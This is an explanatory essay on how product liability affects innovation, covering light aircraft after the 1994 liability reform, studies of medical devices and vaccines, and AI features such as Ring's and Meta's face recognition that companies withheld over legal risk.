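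The second and third exceptions protect people who had not agreed to give up their right to sue. Pilots had, in a sense, agreed, since their associations lobbied hard for the Act and one told Congress that 92% of pilots supported it. Helland and Tabarrok infer from this support that pilots valued cheaper or better aircraft more than the right they would lose.

### A partial revival

About two-thirds of the fleet was already over the age limit when the Act passed, so manufacturers were immediately free of most new claims over those aircraft. By 1997 Cessna's top lawyer estimated that new suits had dropped to less than half their average over the five years before the Act. One manufacturer was defending 80 suits in 2001, down from about 900 in the early 1980s. The Act may not explain that whole drop, because the earlier figure dates from more than a decade before it passed.

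Production restarted quickly. Cessna committed to a new factory in Kansas within months and delivered its first new single-engine aircraft in 1996. Piper came out of bankruptcy in 1995, during which potential buyers could not value the company because nobody knew what lawsuits over its old aircraft would cost. Warwick (1999) reported that US manufacturers' shipments of piston aircraft rose from just under 500 in 1994 to more than 1,500 in 1998. Cessna accounted for 775 of the 1998 shipments, well short of the 2,000 a year it had promised.

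The industry never came close to regaining its former size. The *General Aviation Aircraft Shipment Report* (2026), from the manufacturers' trade association GAMA, gives the latest full-year figures.

| Year | All US-made general aviation aircraft | US-made piston aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 17,811 | 17,032 |
| 1994 | 928 | just under 500 |
| 2025 | 2,316 | 1,290 |

Piston production in 2025 was more than two and a half times its 1994 level but under 8% of its 1978 level. Worldwide totals for 2025 are higher, at 3,230 aircraft of all types and 1,782 with piston engines. They include European makers, so they are not comparable with the American figure for 1978. In the first half of 2026 worldwide piston deliveries slipped from 811 to 786. (Australian Flying's *Piston aeroplane deliveries slump in Q2 2026* (2026) gives these as figures for the second quarter, but 811 matches GAMA's total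 for the first two quarters of 2025.)

### How much of the collapse did lawsuits cause?

Only a small part of the lost production came back after the Act removed most of the old claims, which suggests that lawsuits were not the only cause of the decline. Opponents of the Act, mainly trial lawyers and consumer groups, blamed recessions in the early 1980s and early 1990s, a shrinking number of pilots, a federal luxury tax and overproduction in the late 1970s. They also pointed out that Cessna and Beech were together making about $100 million a year, and argued that the firms had chosen to concentrate on more profitable jets.

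The timing rules out some of these as the main cause. The luxury tax began in 1991, long after the fall. The economy grew for most of 1983 to 1990, but buyers did not return. Fuel prices rose sharply after 1979, but oil prices collapsed in 1986 and sales stayed low. Other changes are harder to dismiss. Congress ended flight-training benefits for many veterans in the early 1980s, which would have reduced the supply of new pilots. In 1986, the year Cessna closed its piston lines, Congress also abolished a tax credit for business investment, which made new aircraft more expensive for companies.

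The glut of aircraft is probably the strongest rival explanation. Makers had sold tens of thousands of planes in a few years, and a 1978 plane could do nearly everything a new one could. Recent buyers did not need another, and everyone else could buy used. This would explain why sales fell by about 85% between 1979 and 1985, before Cessna left the market, and why they stayed low through the recovery. Liability costs could also have contributed. When sales fall, a fixed legal bill adds much more to the cost of each new aircraft, and a plentiful supply of used planes prevents the maker from raising prices to cover it.

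Prices after 1994 suggest that the claimed liability cost of $70,000 to $100,000 per aircraft was either overstated for ordinary models or mostly unaffected by the Act. After adjusting for inflation, Cessna's standard four-seater, the 172, cost only $3,000 less in 1997 than in 1986, though the newer version had a better engine system, seats and instruments. But the average price of new aircraft rose in real terms between 1994 and 2001, although a large saving on liability should have lowered it.

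Insurance costs did not fall much either. Manufacturers' premiums stopped rising after the Act, but premiums tripled for some maintenance shops, flight schools and aircraft rental businesses. Rodriguez explains that plaintiffs' lawyers had turned to these businesses, which the Act often did not protect. Helland and Tabarrok thought injured owners were unlikely to recover damages from other parties, because a distributor or lessor can usually raise the same defenses as the manufacturer. However, a mechanic who did faulty work cannot use those defenses, so some of the liability probably moved to maintenance.

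The Act also did less for new aircraft than for old ones. A maker remained liable for a new plane's first 18 years, and at 7% interest, a dollar of damages 19 years away is worth only about 28 cents today. The relief came mainly from the old fleet, and Cessna had found that the old fleet's liability costs did not depend on whether it was building new planes. That relief could still have encouraged production by freeing cash and making it possible to value firms like Piper. Meyer says that Cessna also had a political reason to resume production, because it had promised Congress at four hearings that it would do so if the Act passed. Its new factory is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of liability costs than it seems.

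The Act stayed in force throughout the later swings in output, so it did not cause them. Makers delivered 600 piston aircraft in the first quarter of 2006 and 221 in the first quarter of 2014, according to General Aviation News' *Airplane shipments and billings up in first quarter of year* (2014). The trade group NBAA (2014) reports 933 for all of 2013, when deliveries were still depressed after the 2008 recession. GAMA reports that annual piston deliveries then rose from 1,324 in 2019 to 1,772 in 2024.

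Liability probably made a severe slump worse and kept some firms from producing during it. The examples of Unison and the manuals hold however much liability contributed to the slump, because lawsuits could lead a company to shelve an ignition system or delete a page from a manual even if a glut of used aircraft caused most of the drop in sales.

### Kits and new companies

Aircraft companies can reduce their legal exposure by selling kits. The company supplies parts and plans, and the owner does most of the construction, so it is harder to hold the company responsible for a fault. A kit also doesn't need the FAA certification that a factory-built model does, which makes new designs cheaper to try. It is therefore difficult to tell whether a designer who chose kits was avoiding lawsuits or regulators.

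The brothers Alan and Dale Klapmeier started Cirrus as a kit company and later moved to factory-built aircraft. Ed Bolen, who worked on the Act as a Senate aide and later led the manufacturers' association, told AIN thirty years later that the statute of repose "probably" encouraged the move, though this is one supporter's guess. Cirrus and Lancair, another new company, each delivered their first certified piston aircraft in 1999.

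In 2025 Cirrus delivered 691 piston aircraft, compared with 311 for Cessna and 230 for Piper. Unlike these older rivals, Cirrus had no aircraft from the 1940s that it could be sued over. The Act reduced that advantage by protecting the rivals from such suits. The Act could not bar any suit over a factory-built Cirrus until 2017, when the first of them turned 18.

Newcomers also had no old fleet in the late 1980s, when Cessna had left the field and Piper was failing. If old aircraft had been the only problem, that would have been a very good time to enter. Newcomers didn't rush in, which suggests that something else also discouraged them, such as weak demand, the cost of certification or the liability they expected on new aircraft.

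### Why did accidents fall when the right to sue ended?

General aviation accidents fell from 10.67 per 100,000 flight hours in 1983 to 6.56 in 2002, with no lasting rise after 1994, although opponents of the Act had predicted that it would make flying more dangerous. The rate had already been falling for years before the Act, so these figures alone don't show how the Act affected safety.

The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used the age limit to separate the two. When an aircraft turns 18, its owner loses the right to sue the manufacturer, but the aircraft itself is the same as it was the day before. They compared aircraft on either side of the limit, before and after 1994:

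effect of the Act = change in accident risk for aircraft over 18 − change in accident risk for aircraft under 18

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as better weather forecasts. It does not remove the effects of aging or of differences between models, so Helland and Tabarrok also adjusted for age, model, year of manufacture, type of owner and approved uses.

The study used registration and accident records for more than 210,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003, excluding helicopters and aircraft from before 1937. Because accidents are rare, it sampled 10,000 aircraft that had been in at least one and 10,000 that had not, then weighted the two groups to match their real proportions of 13% and 87%. The sample contained 367,176 observations, each covering one aircraft for one year.

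Helland and Tabarrok's preferred estimate, from the detailed data, is that accidents fell by about 11%, or roughly 0.08 percentage points from a yearly accident risk of 0.74%. Other ways of adjusting for age gave results from 10% to 19%. A rough first regression, on only 44 yearly averages, showed a 38% fall, which they present as preliminary.

A second test used only the years after 1994 and followed aircraft as they turned 18. It found a fall of 11.6%, almost the same as the first test, and alternative estimates ranged from 6.5% to 9%. The effect disappeared in a check that treated the Act as if it had passed in 1987. A comparison of only 17-year-old and 19-year-old aircraft showed a fall of about 16%, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

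Their explanation is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear part of the loss. In a made-up example, an extra inspection costs a pilot $150 and prevents an expected $200 of damage. If the pilot expects to recover 40% of any loss from the manufacturer, the inspection saves him only $120, so he skips it. Once he can no longer sue, it saves him the full $200, so he pays for it. He may also decide that some flights are no longer worth the risk.

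There is some direct evidence of both responses. The share of older aircraft in active use fell by about 5%. The share of flying hours at night, when accidents are more often fatal, fell by about two-thirds from an average of 13%. Average hours flown also appeared to fall, but the main estimate was not statistically significant. All three results come from a survey with only two years of data after the Act.

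Helland and Tabarrok used accident reports to study precautions. Pilots who crash are not typical pilots, so the researchers concentrated on accidents that investigators had blamed on weather alone, which should involve a more random selection. In these accidents, crews of aircraft whose manufacturers were no longer liable were about 5 percentage points more likely to be wearing seat belts, 13 points more likely to have filed a flight plan, and 14 points more likely to have had the aircraft inspected within the past year. There was no clear change in instrument ratings or in the review that pilots must pass every two years.

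Those separate estimates did not adjust for the calendar year, so a general increase in seat-belt use after 1994 could look like an effect of the Act. With that adjustment, a combined measure of all the precautions still rose by about 10% among the weather accidents, but by only 1% or 2% among accidents of every kind.

The result for severity is harder to explain, because only minor accidents fell, and they make up 12% of the total. Nearly all of them would have had to disappear to produce an 11% drop overall, which Helland and Tabarrok themselves consider too large to believe. They suggest that pilots already had strong reasons to avoid serious crashes, so any extra care would show up in minor accidents. But people rarely have much reason to sue a manufacturer over minor damage. Owners may also have reported fewer minor accidents once a report could no longer support a claim. Either way,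 the finding weakens the paper's estimate that the Act prevented about 58 deaths a year, which assumes that fatal accidents fell too.

The study cannot show whether manufacturers take less care when they are less exposed to lawsuits. An aircraft that turned 18 in 1995 was built in 1977, and its designers expected the company to be liable for it indefinitely. The 1994 Act could not change that design. Helland and Tabarrok chose these aircraft because a fixed design let them isolate the behavior of pilots and owners. They suggest that the Act may have produced close to the ideal amount of care for much of the existing fleet, because manufacturers had designed those aircraft while fully liable and owners now bore their own losses.

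That combination was available only for aircraft that already existed. A company designing a plane after 1994 knew that its liability would end after 18 years, and could have chosen its safety features accordingly. Helland and Tabarrok also warn that aviation is unusual, because regulators supervise it closely and pilots have plenty of information about the risks. AI firms also differ from aircraft makers because they can change a chatbot that people are already using. If an AI firm's liability ended, its users might become more careful, but the firm could also loosen the chatbot's safeguards immediately.

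## What do studies of medical devices, vaccines and other products show?

The slump in aircraft sales had too many possible causes to show how liability affects new products in general. Economists have looked for clearer evidence in other industries, mostly medical ones, by comparing firms, states or types of product with different exposure to liability. Some found that more liability was associated with more innovation.

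### Can liability encourage innovation?

A firm that expects to pay for injuries can save money by inventing a safer product. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, tested whether this incentive outweighs the discouraging effect of lawsuits. They compared large US manufacturers' liability insurance costs in the 1980s with their research intensity, meaning research spending relative to sales. Liability raised research intensity by 15% at the average level of liability costs, but lowered it at very high levels. The link was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were responding to design-defect suits.

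The reversal at high levels makes sense because a firm can also avoid claims by dropping the product. Viscusi writes in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012) that when expected liability costs are substantial, a firm's best choice is often to withdraw a product or never launch it.

Viscusi and Moore compared different firms at about the same time, so they could not see how a firm's research changed as its liability did. Inventive firms may simply attract more lawsuits. Viscusi reports that industries with fast technological change have high liability costs relative to sales, which he takes as a sign that courts dislike novelty. He concedes that cause and effect are hard to separate, and adds that customers might not think the extra safety worth its price.

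*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) isolates the effect of the law better, although it studies the liability of doctors rather than manufacturers. Many US states cap the damages that patients can win for pain, suffering and other non-economic harm. Between 1985 and 2005, 25 states introduced or changed such caps, and some state courts struck them down. Like the aircraft study, the paper could therefore use a difference-in-differences comparison, which takes the change in outcomes in states where the law changed and subtracts the change over the same period in the other states.

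In the 2016 draft, inventors in a state applied for about 14% fewer medical device patents when a cap limited liability. A typical state without a cap produced 28 such patents a year, so a cap would mean about four fewer.

The explanation is that doctors buy some devices to avoid being sued. In Galasso and Luo's model, a doctor chooses the device with the highest value of

benefit to the patient − chance of a bad outcome × cost of a bad outcome to the doctor

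Suppose, using invented numbers, that an old device has a benefit of 50 points and a 30% chance of a bad outcome, while a new one has a benefit of 45 points and a 20% chance. If the doctor loses 80 points from a bad outcome, the old device scores 26 and the new one 29, so the doctor buys the new one. If a cap on damages halves that loss to 40 points, the old device scores 38 and the new one 37, so the doctor chooses the old one and the inventor of the safer device loses a customer. A cap also makes doctors more willing to try devices that are riskier but much better, which encourages inventors to develop them. On average, the reduced demand for safer devices had the larger effect.

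Several checks support this account. Patenting fell most in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopedics, and did not clearly change in dentistry or optics. The caps did not affect the number of patents on non-medical measuring instruments, or the number of device patents that were most or least valuable, judged by how often later patents cited them. The result for device patents fits the model, in which doctors buy excellent devices and reject poor ones whatever the law is. However, the lost patents were not necessarily a loss to medicine, because a device that doctors buy mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits may do little for patients.

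Publicity can have a similar effect to liability. In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo (2021) studied what followed widely reported accidents with CT scanners, which use radiation to make images of the body. Innovation rose across the industry, especially in features that reduce the risk from radiation. A safety improvement that follows a scandal is therefore weak evidence that the firm feared being sued.

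### Why DuPont stopped selling to implant makers

The clearest case of liability suppressing innovation involves a polymer that DuPont, a large chemical company, sold to Vitek, the leading US maker of artificial jaw joints. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the plastic. Surgeons liked the implants at first, but they began to break apart and damage bone. Many patients sued, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which could still pay.

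*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that 1,605 patients and spouses brought 651 suits against DuPont over jaw implants. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Its total revenue from the implants, at five cents each, had been a few thousand dollars.

DuPont then refused to sell materials for any permanent implant. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which faced suits over silicone breast implants, stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In a survey for the device manufacturers' trade association, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared product liability suits. The association had an interest in this result because it wanted Congress to act, but the suppliers' conduct matched their answers. Many suppliers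 that stayed in the market demanded that customers promise to cover the suppliers' legal losses and prove that they could afford to.

A supplier in this position might be expected to raise its price instead of leaving. Galasso and Luo's model shows why that may not work. Suppose the material costs nothing to make, and that the most each buyer would pay for a unit is spread evenly between zero and $1. The supplier's most profitable price is then

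($1 + expected legal cost per unit) ÷ 2

With no legal cost, the supplier charges 50 cents and half the buyers pay. An expected legal cost of 60 cents raises the price to 80 cents, which only a fifth of buyers pay. Once the legal cost reaches $1, no buyer will pay enough to cover it, so the supplier leaves the market. It loses little by leaving if most of its revenue comes from elsewhere. Polymer suppliers, for example, earned only a tiny fraction as much from implants as from industries such as cars and textiles.

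Suppliers also had little chance of charging risky customers more than safe ones. They knew less than the implant makers about how the finished device would work. Writing a separate contract for each small buyer would have cost more than the sale was worth, so refusing everybody was cheaper.

The contraceptive maker G. D. Searle made a similar calculation about its Copper-7 intrauterine device. Viscusi recounts that the company spent $1.5 million in a single year successfully defending four lawsuits over the device. That was about 14% of the device's $11 million in annual sales, and Searle discontinued it.

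Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, measured what happened to implant makers after their suppliers left. The 2019 draft covers 46,645 US medical device patents from 1985 to 1995. They searched the patents' wording with a program to find narrow technical categories made up mostly of implants, such as artificial vocal cords. They then compared these categories with other medical devices before and after Vitek's bankruptcy, leaving out jaw and breast implants so that those products' failures would not account for the result.

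After 1990, implant patenting was 36% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with patenting of other devices. The gap widened each year as more suppliers withdrew. Applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for high-risk implants also fell, so fewer inventions were reaching the market.

Two findings suggest that the shortage of materials caused much of the cutback by implant makers, rather than patients' loss of confidence in implants or the makers' own fear of being sued. The number of implant operations did not fall relative to other procedures. Patenting by American firms did fall relative to patenting by foreign firms, which sold implants in the same US market but could more easily buy materials abroad. The suppliers' own research was unaffected, and even DuPont kept patenting polymers at the usual rate.

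Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost patients, hospitals and manufacturers at least $4.1 billion a year. They call the estimate illustrative, and it mostly leaves out the injuries that some of those devices would have caused.

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act to bring the suppliers back. It protects a company that sells raw materials or parts for implants if the material is not defective and the company did not help design, test or produce the implant. Long-standing legal doctrines already protected such suppliers in most cases, which is why DuPont kept winning. The Act mainly helped by letting a supplier ask a court to dismiss the case early, before it had spent ten years and $40 million. By 2016 suppliers had invoked the Act in five cases and won all five.

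Implant patenting by US firms returned to its earlier level relative to patenting of other devices four or five years after the Act. It did not then rise above that level, so the missing inventions of the 1990s were probably lost rather than delayed. The Act may not explain the whole recovery, because implant makers had also been finding substitute materials and offering suppliers better legal protection.

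This history gives some support to Eric Goldman's fear that AI firms will stop licensing their models if courts hold them liable for what customers build. Galasso and Luo expect the same problem wherever a rich company supplies many small ones that lawsuits would bankrupt, and they name AI as a likely example. But licensing is a major business for the leading AI firms, so they would not give it up as easily as DuPont gave up implants. They are more likely to refuse one risky group of customers, such as start-ups offering therapy by chatbot, if the revenue from that group is small.

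### New products during a mass lawsuit

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied companies that were sued over their own products, whereas DuPont was a supplier that had done nothing wrong. They followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020, using FDA applications to count new products. For lawsuits, they used multidistrict litigation, a procedure in which one federal judge handles the early stages of similar suits from around the country. The data included 37 of these mass litigations, against 16 of the firms, with 215,483 individual cases in total.

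The study divides devices into 2,089 narrow categories, only 28 of which ever faced mass litigation. In a year without active litigation, a firm that was sued at some point over products in a category had a 37% chance of applying to sell at least one new product in that category. During litigation, that chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. The litigation typically lasted about seven years.

Other companies that sold the same kind of device also introduced fewer new products, though the drop was about half as large as at the firms facing suits. Neither group cut back in other categories, even closely related ones, and the firms facing suits introduced slightly more products elsewhere in the same medical specialty. Around the second year after the litigation ended, those firms were again introducing products in the litigated category at the earlier rate.

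The rate of new products fell soon after the suits began and stayed low until they ended, in both long and short cases. If firms had only needed time to design something safer, new products should have started to reappear after a few years, whether or not the case was over. Galasso and Luo suggest that firms were waiting because plaintiffs might use a redesign as evidence that the original was defective, and people in the industry told them that this was a real worry. If that is why firms waited, the lawsuits delayed some of the improvements that they were supposed to encourage.

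Most of the litigation ended in settlement, and the drop in new products was not significantly different when courts had found for the manufacturer. Much of the burden seems to have come from being sued at all, as with DuPont and the aircraft maker Beech.

The firms' patenting in the affected fields did not fall and may have risen, and a larger share of their patents mentioned safety or the prevention of faults. Devices launched during a litigation later drew fewer reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths than those launched before it, and devices launched afterwards drew fewer still. The share of reports that involved injury or death also fell. Galasso and Luo had no data on how often doctors used each device, so some of the improvement could reflect lower use, or doctors avoiding litigated types of device for their sickest patients. The increase in the share of patents mentioning safety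 does not depend on how devices were used, and it also suggests that devices became safer.

A dangerous device could lead to both lawsuits and a pause in new products, even if the lawsuits didn't cause the pause. When Galasso and Luo compared each litigated category only with the firm's most similar products in the same year, the estimated effect halved and was only weakly significant. So they looked for changes in the number of lawsuits that had little to do with how dangerous the devices were, and found two that came from the way the FDA regulates devices.

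Manufacturers must report medical device injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, which normally publishes the reports, and plaintiffs' lawyers search them for potential cases. From 1999 to 2019, however, the FDA let manufacturers of about 100 types of device file summaries in an unpublished database that almost nobody knew about. It held millions of reports by the time Kaiser Health News revealed it in 2019. Galasso and Luo found that only the published reports made litigation more likely. The hidden reports were not obviously milder, since 39% of them involved injury or death, compared with about 36% of the public ones. How often a company is sued therefore depends partly on what outsiders can find out, as well as on how much harm its products do.

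The other was the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). The riskiest devices, such as implanted defibrillators, need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to give the FDA scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective. Most other devices need only be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Court held that patients could not use state law to challenge features that the FDA had reviewed during premarket approval. This displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption.

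After *Riegel*, litigation over devices with premarket approval fell relative to litigation over other high-risk devices. The suits that continued were no longer associated with a drop in new products. Galasso and Luo think this is because those suits were more often about manufacturing faults, which a company can fix without changing the device's design.

When Galasso and Luo used only the differences in litigation that came from the hidden database or from *Riegel*, they found that lawsuits reduced new products by more than in their main estimate. That makes it more likely that the lawsuits caused the pause. They conclude that the harm to innovation is temporary and confined to the products in dispute, but a seven-year pause is long for patients who need a better version of those products.

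### Childhood vaccines

Vaccine makers received broader protection than device makers. In the years before 1986, parents brought a growing number of suits over vaccine injuries, many about the whooping cough component of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine. A version without that component was also sold, and the component added almost nothing to production costs, so the economist Richard Manning compared the two prices to estimate the cost of liability. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2010) reports his finding that liability accounted for up to 90% of the combined vaccine's price.

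The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a federal program that compensates injured people without requiring proof that the manufacturer was at fault. A tax on each vaccine funds the program, and in return the act largely shields manufacturers from lawsuits. Philipson and colleagues found that vaccine prices rose rapidly with the number of lawsuits before the program began and fell afterward. They found no evidence that vaccines became less safe.

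Some researchers argue that liability adds little when a regulator already checks the same thing. If the FDA enforces a minimum level of safety and tells the public about the risks, liability mostly raises the price, and some people go without a product that would have helped them. They limit this argument to matters the regulator oversees, and would keep liability for fraud.

The vaccine program removed a chilling effect while still compensating people who were hurt, so it does not show what would happen if a law removed liability without replacing it. Unlike chatbots, vaccines also go through large clinical trials before anyone can sell them.

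### Is product liability worth its cost?

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), the law and economics scholars A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell applied similar reasoning to a much wider range of products. They argued that for widely sold products, the costs of liability may well exceed its benefits. A company that sells millions of units already has reason to make them safe, because news of injuries drives customers away and regulators set their own standards. Many victims also have insurance that pays their medical bills. Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. Polinsky and Shavell estimated that about a dollar goes on legal and administrative costs for every dollar a victim receives. They also cited research on light aircraft, cars and the whooping cough vaccine that found little sign that liability made those products safer.

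Law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010). They thought that a few studies of three industries were far too little evidence for such a sweeping conclusion, and that Polinsky and Shavell had too much faith in markets and regulators. They also objected to judging the law only by its effects on safety and compensation. In their view, tort law gives injured people the power to hold whoever wronged them to account, which an insurance payment does not.

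The later device study supports Goldberg and Zipursky on safety, because medical devices seem to have become safer after lawsuits even though they are widely sold and the FDA regulates them. On the other side, Viscusi cites research by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that links limits on tort liability to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths in the United States between 1981 and 2000. That study compared states that had passed several kinds of reform with states that had not, so it provides little evidence about product liability in particular.

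Polinsky and Shavell's argument applies best to AI harms that attract publicity. When someone dies after using a chatbot with a billion users, the press attention gives its maker a strong commercial reason to prevent such deaths, even if nobody can sue. The argument is weaker for harms that users don't notice. Viscusi, who is generally critical of product liability, accepts that it can be useful when the manufacturer knows about a risk and customers do not. General-purpose chatbots also have no equivalent of FDA approval in the United States, so there is less regulation for liability to duplicate.

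### How far do these findings apply to AI?

These studies measured research spending, patents and new products, but none measured whether firms weakened their products' features. A firm can do that without changing any of the three measures. If a device maker removed a useful function and sent the new version to the FDA for approval, Galasso and Luo's data would record it as a new product. An AI firm could release a new model every few months while making each one more reluctant to discuss medicine. So even where the studies find no fall in innovation, they can't rule out a large amount of this kind of over-deterrence.

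Studies of medical devices and other products come closer to detecting withheld capabilities. DuPont kept making the polymer but refused to sell it to one group of customers. The device firms kept patenting while they launched fewer products, so they probably knew how to make some improvements several years before they offered them. An AI firm could similarly continue its research during a lawsuit but delay the release.

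A manufacturer may need the FDA's permission to sell a redesigned hip implant, but an AI firm can make a chatbot already in use refuse a type of request within days. The firm is therefore more likely to respond to a lawsuit by weakening its current product than by postponing the next one. It can restore the feature just as quickly if the legal risk passes, so the damage need not last as long as it did for implants.

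The fear that a redesign will become evidence also applies to software. If a firm adds a safeguard while a suit is pending, the plaintiff's lawyers can ask why it was not there before. But leaving a known danger in place is harder to defend when removing it takes a day, and every new injury could bring another claim. Device makers often chose to wait, but waiting will probably cost AI firms more.

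The finding that lawsuits affect only a narrow category of products is the least likely to carry over to AI. Large device companies have separate divisions, so a suit over hip implants need not affect the division that makes pacemakers. An AI firm may use one model for tutoring, programming and medical questions. If a suit over one use leads the firm to train that model to be more cautious, the model may become more cautious in the other uses too.

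## Which AI features have been held back, and was liability the reason?

Unison told Congress that it had shelved its electronic ignition because it feared lawsuits, and it brought the product back after the law changed. AI firms rarely explain themselves so clearly. Anyone who suspects that liability lies behind a missing AI feature has to rely on indirect evidence, and four questions help to sort it:

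- Did the firm cite legal risk?
- Did the change follow a lawsuit or the threat of one?
- Did the firm have another reason that would have been enough by itself?
- Did the firm restore the feature when its legal exposure fell?

A firm's stated motives are weak evidence of whether liability was the reason it held back a feature. Companies that want looser rules have a reason to blame the law, as aircraft makers did in the 1980s, while anything a company says about its product's dangers during a lawsuit can be quoted by the plaintiff's lawyers, which gives it a reason to keep quiet. Timing is also weak evidence, because lawsuits, bad publicity and regulators' questions tend to arrive together.

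The fourth question is the most useful, but it is rarely possible to answer because most AI firms' legal exposure has been rising. Comparing places can serve the same purpose. If a firm sells a feature in one state but withholds it in a neighboring state with stricter law, the danger, cost and publicity are about the same in both, so they can't explain the difference.

### Doorbells that recognize visitors

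Familiar Faces, a feature of Amazon's Ring home cameras, lets owners label the people who come to their door so that later alerts include the visitor's name. Before the launch, Biometric Update's *The fight over Ring's new facial recognition feature* reported that Ring would not offer it in Illinois, Texas or the city of Portland, Oregon. The feature was still unavailable there in June 2026 because of biometric privacy laws, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature*. These laws cover data that can identify someone by their body, such as a faceprint, the set of measurements that software uses to recognize a face.

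To recognize familiar visitors, Ring's software has to scan every face the camera sees, including those of mail carriers and children selling things for school. Many states require a company to get people's consent before it collects their faceprints. A camera's owner can consent to the scan, but a stranger walking up to the door has had no chance to. Ring also matches faces on its own servers and keeps data on unnamed visitors for 30 to 180 days, so the company would have a hard time arguing that only its customers collect the faceprints.

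Breaking biometric privacy law is especially expensive in Illinois, where people can sue for at least $1,000 each without proving that they lost any money. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Facebook's owner agreed to pay $650 million to Illinois users in 2021 over the site's old face recognition system, and $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle claims over the same system under Texas law.

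EFF asked Ring whether the feature would also be available in the roughly 16 states that require people to opt in before a company processes their sensitive data. Ring (2025) replied that it expected customers to obey the law and that its app would remind them that they might need consent. Ring withheld the feature in the two states where another company had already paid a very large sum, but did not announce the same limit for other states with consent rules. Its choice of states seems to follow the cost of breaking the law more closely than the wording of the law. However, the state laws differ in detail, and Ring's lawyers may have thought the feature was legal in some of these places. In Portland, Ring may just be obeying the city's restrictions on private companies' use of face recognition.

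Other motives don't easily explain why Ring withheld the feature in these three places. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts urged Amazon to drop it altogether, and EFF's criticism applied to the whole country. A stalker could misuse the feature as easily in Indiana as in Illinois. According to the complaint in *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc.*, a suit over the use of the feature elsewhere, Ring told The Washington Post that it was leaving out the three places because of their strict laws.

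The complaint uses this against Amazon, arguing that Ring has shown it can follow biometric privacy laws but has chosen not to give people elsewhere in the country the same respect. If courts accept the argument, withholding a feature in one state would help plaintiffs in others and give firms a reason to treat every state alike. Medical device makers had a similar worry that safer redesigns would be used against them.

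Ring's map is good evidence that legal risk can keep an AI feature off the market, but it doesn't show that the law went too far. Someone who walks past a doorbell has not agreed to a face scan, and the Illinois law exists to protect people in that position.

### Facebook's faceprints and Meta's glasses

In November 2021, Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that Facebook would stop recognizing people in photos and would delete the faceprints of more than a billion users. Meta ended the feature everywhere, so comparing places with and without it can't show whether liability was the reason. Jerome Pesenti, Meta's vice president of artificial intelligence, said the company had weighed the benefits "against growing societal concerns, especially as regulators have yet to provide clear rules", according to Associated Press' *Facebook to shut down face recognition system, delete data* (2021).

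More than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in to facial recognition before Meta shut it down, according to Next TV's *Meta Drops Facial Recognition from Facebook*. After the shutdown, Facebook's automatic photo descriptions could no longer tell blind users the names of the people pictured.

The announcement came eight months after the Illinois settlement and two years after Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The Illinois and Texas settlements, which were about face recognition alone, cost Meta just over $2 billion. EFF's total of nearly $7 billion overstates the cost of face recognition because it includes the FTC payment, which settled a broad privacy investigation in which the face recognition settings were only one issue. Meta agreed to the Texas payment almost three years after the shutdown, so ending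 the feature stopped new claims from building up but did not remove existing ones.

In a later post about Meta's glasses, EFF argued that the company had stopped using face recognition "only after it faced the legal and financial consequences". The timing is consistent with that claim. But Facebook was also under fierce public criticism in the autumn of 2021, after a former employee leaked internal documents, and it may have wanted one less controversy. Liability probably mattered a good deal, though it is impossible to say whether Meta would have kept the feature without it.

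Meta's behavior in 2026 suggests that it also worries about publicity. In February The New York Times reported that the company was considering face recognition for its smart glasses. EFF quotes an internal Meta document that proposed a launch "during a dynamic political environment", when the civil society groups likely to attack the company would be busy with other concerns. The quoted passage does not mention courts, and the timing would offer little protection from lawsuits, because plaintiffs' lawyers could file them later.

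On 4 June, WIRED found dormant face recognition code, known inside Meta as NameTag, in the phone app for Meta's smart glasses. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* that the code had been there since January and had reached 50 million phones. It would have turned each face into a biometric signature, stored it on the phone and compared it with later scans. Keeping the signatures off Meta's servers might have reduced both the company's legal exposure and the risk of a leak.

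Meta removed the code the next day and denied that the timing was related to WIRED's report. A spokesman called the feature a pilot and said that Meta had made no "final decision on what to do here, if anything", according to Engadget's *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026). If the article did prompt the removal, embarrassment is a simpler explanation than a sudden change in legal risk, since the biometric laws were the same on 5 June as in January. But potential plaintiffs could now learn about the code from the article, so fear of a lawsuit could have contributed.

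Meta is still interested in facial recognition for its glasses. In a July interview, its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said that blind people's top request was to know who was in the room with them, and that a group working with brain-injured veterans had asked for something similar (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). He stressed that these users wanted to recognize people they already knew, and that Meta did not intend to build a central database of faces. This would be less intrusive than a tool for identifying strangers, but the glasses would still have to scan strangers' faces to determine that the wearer didn't know them, which is the difficulty Ring has in Illinois.

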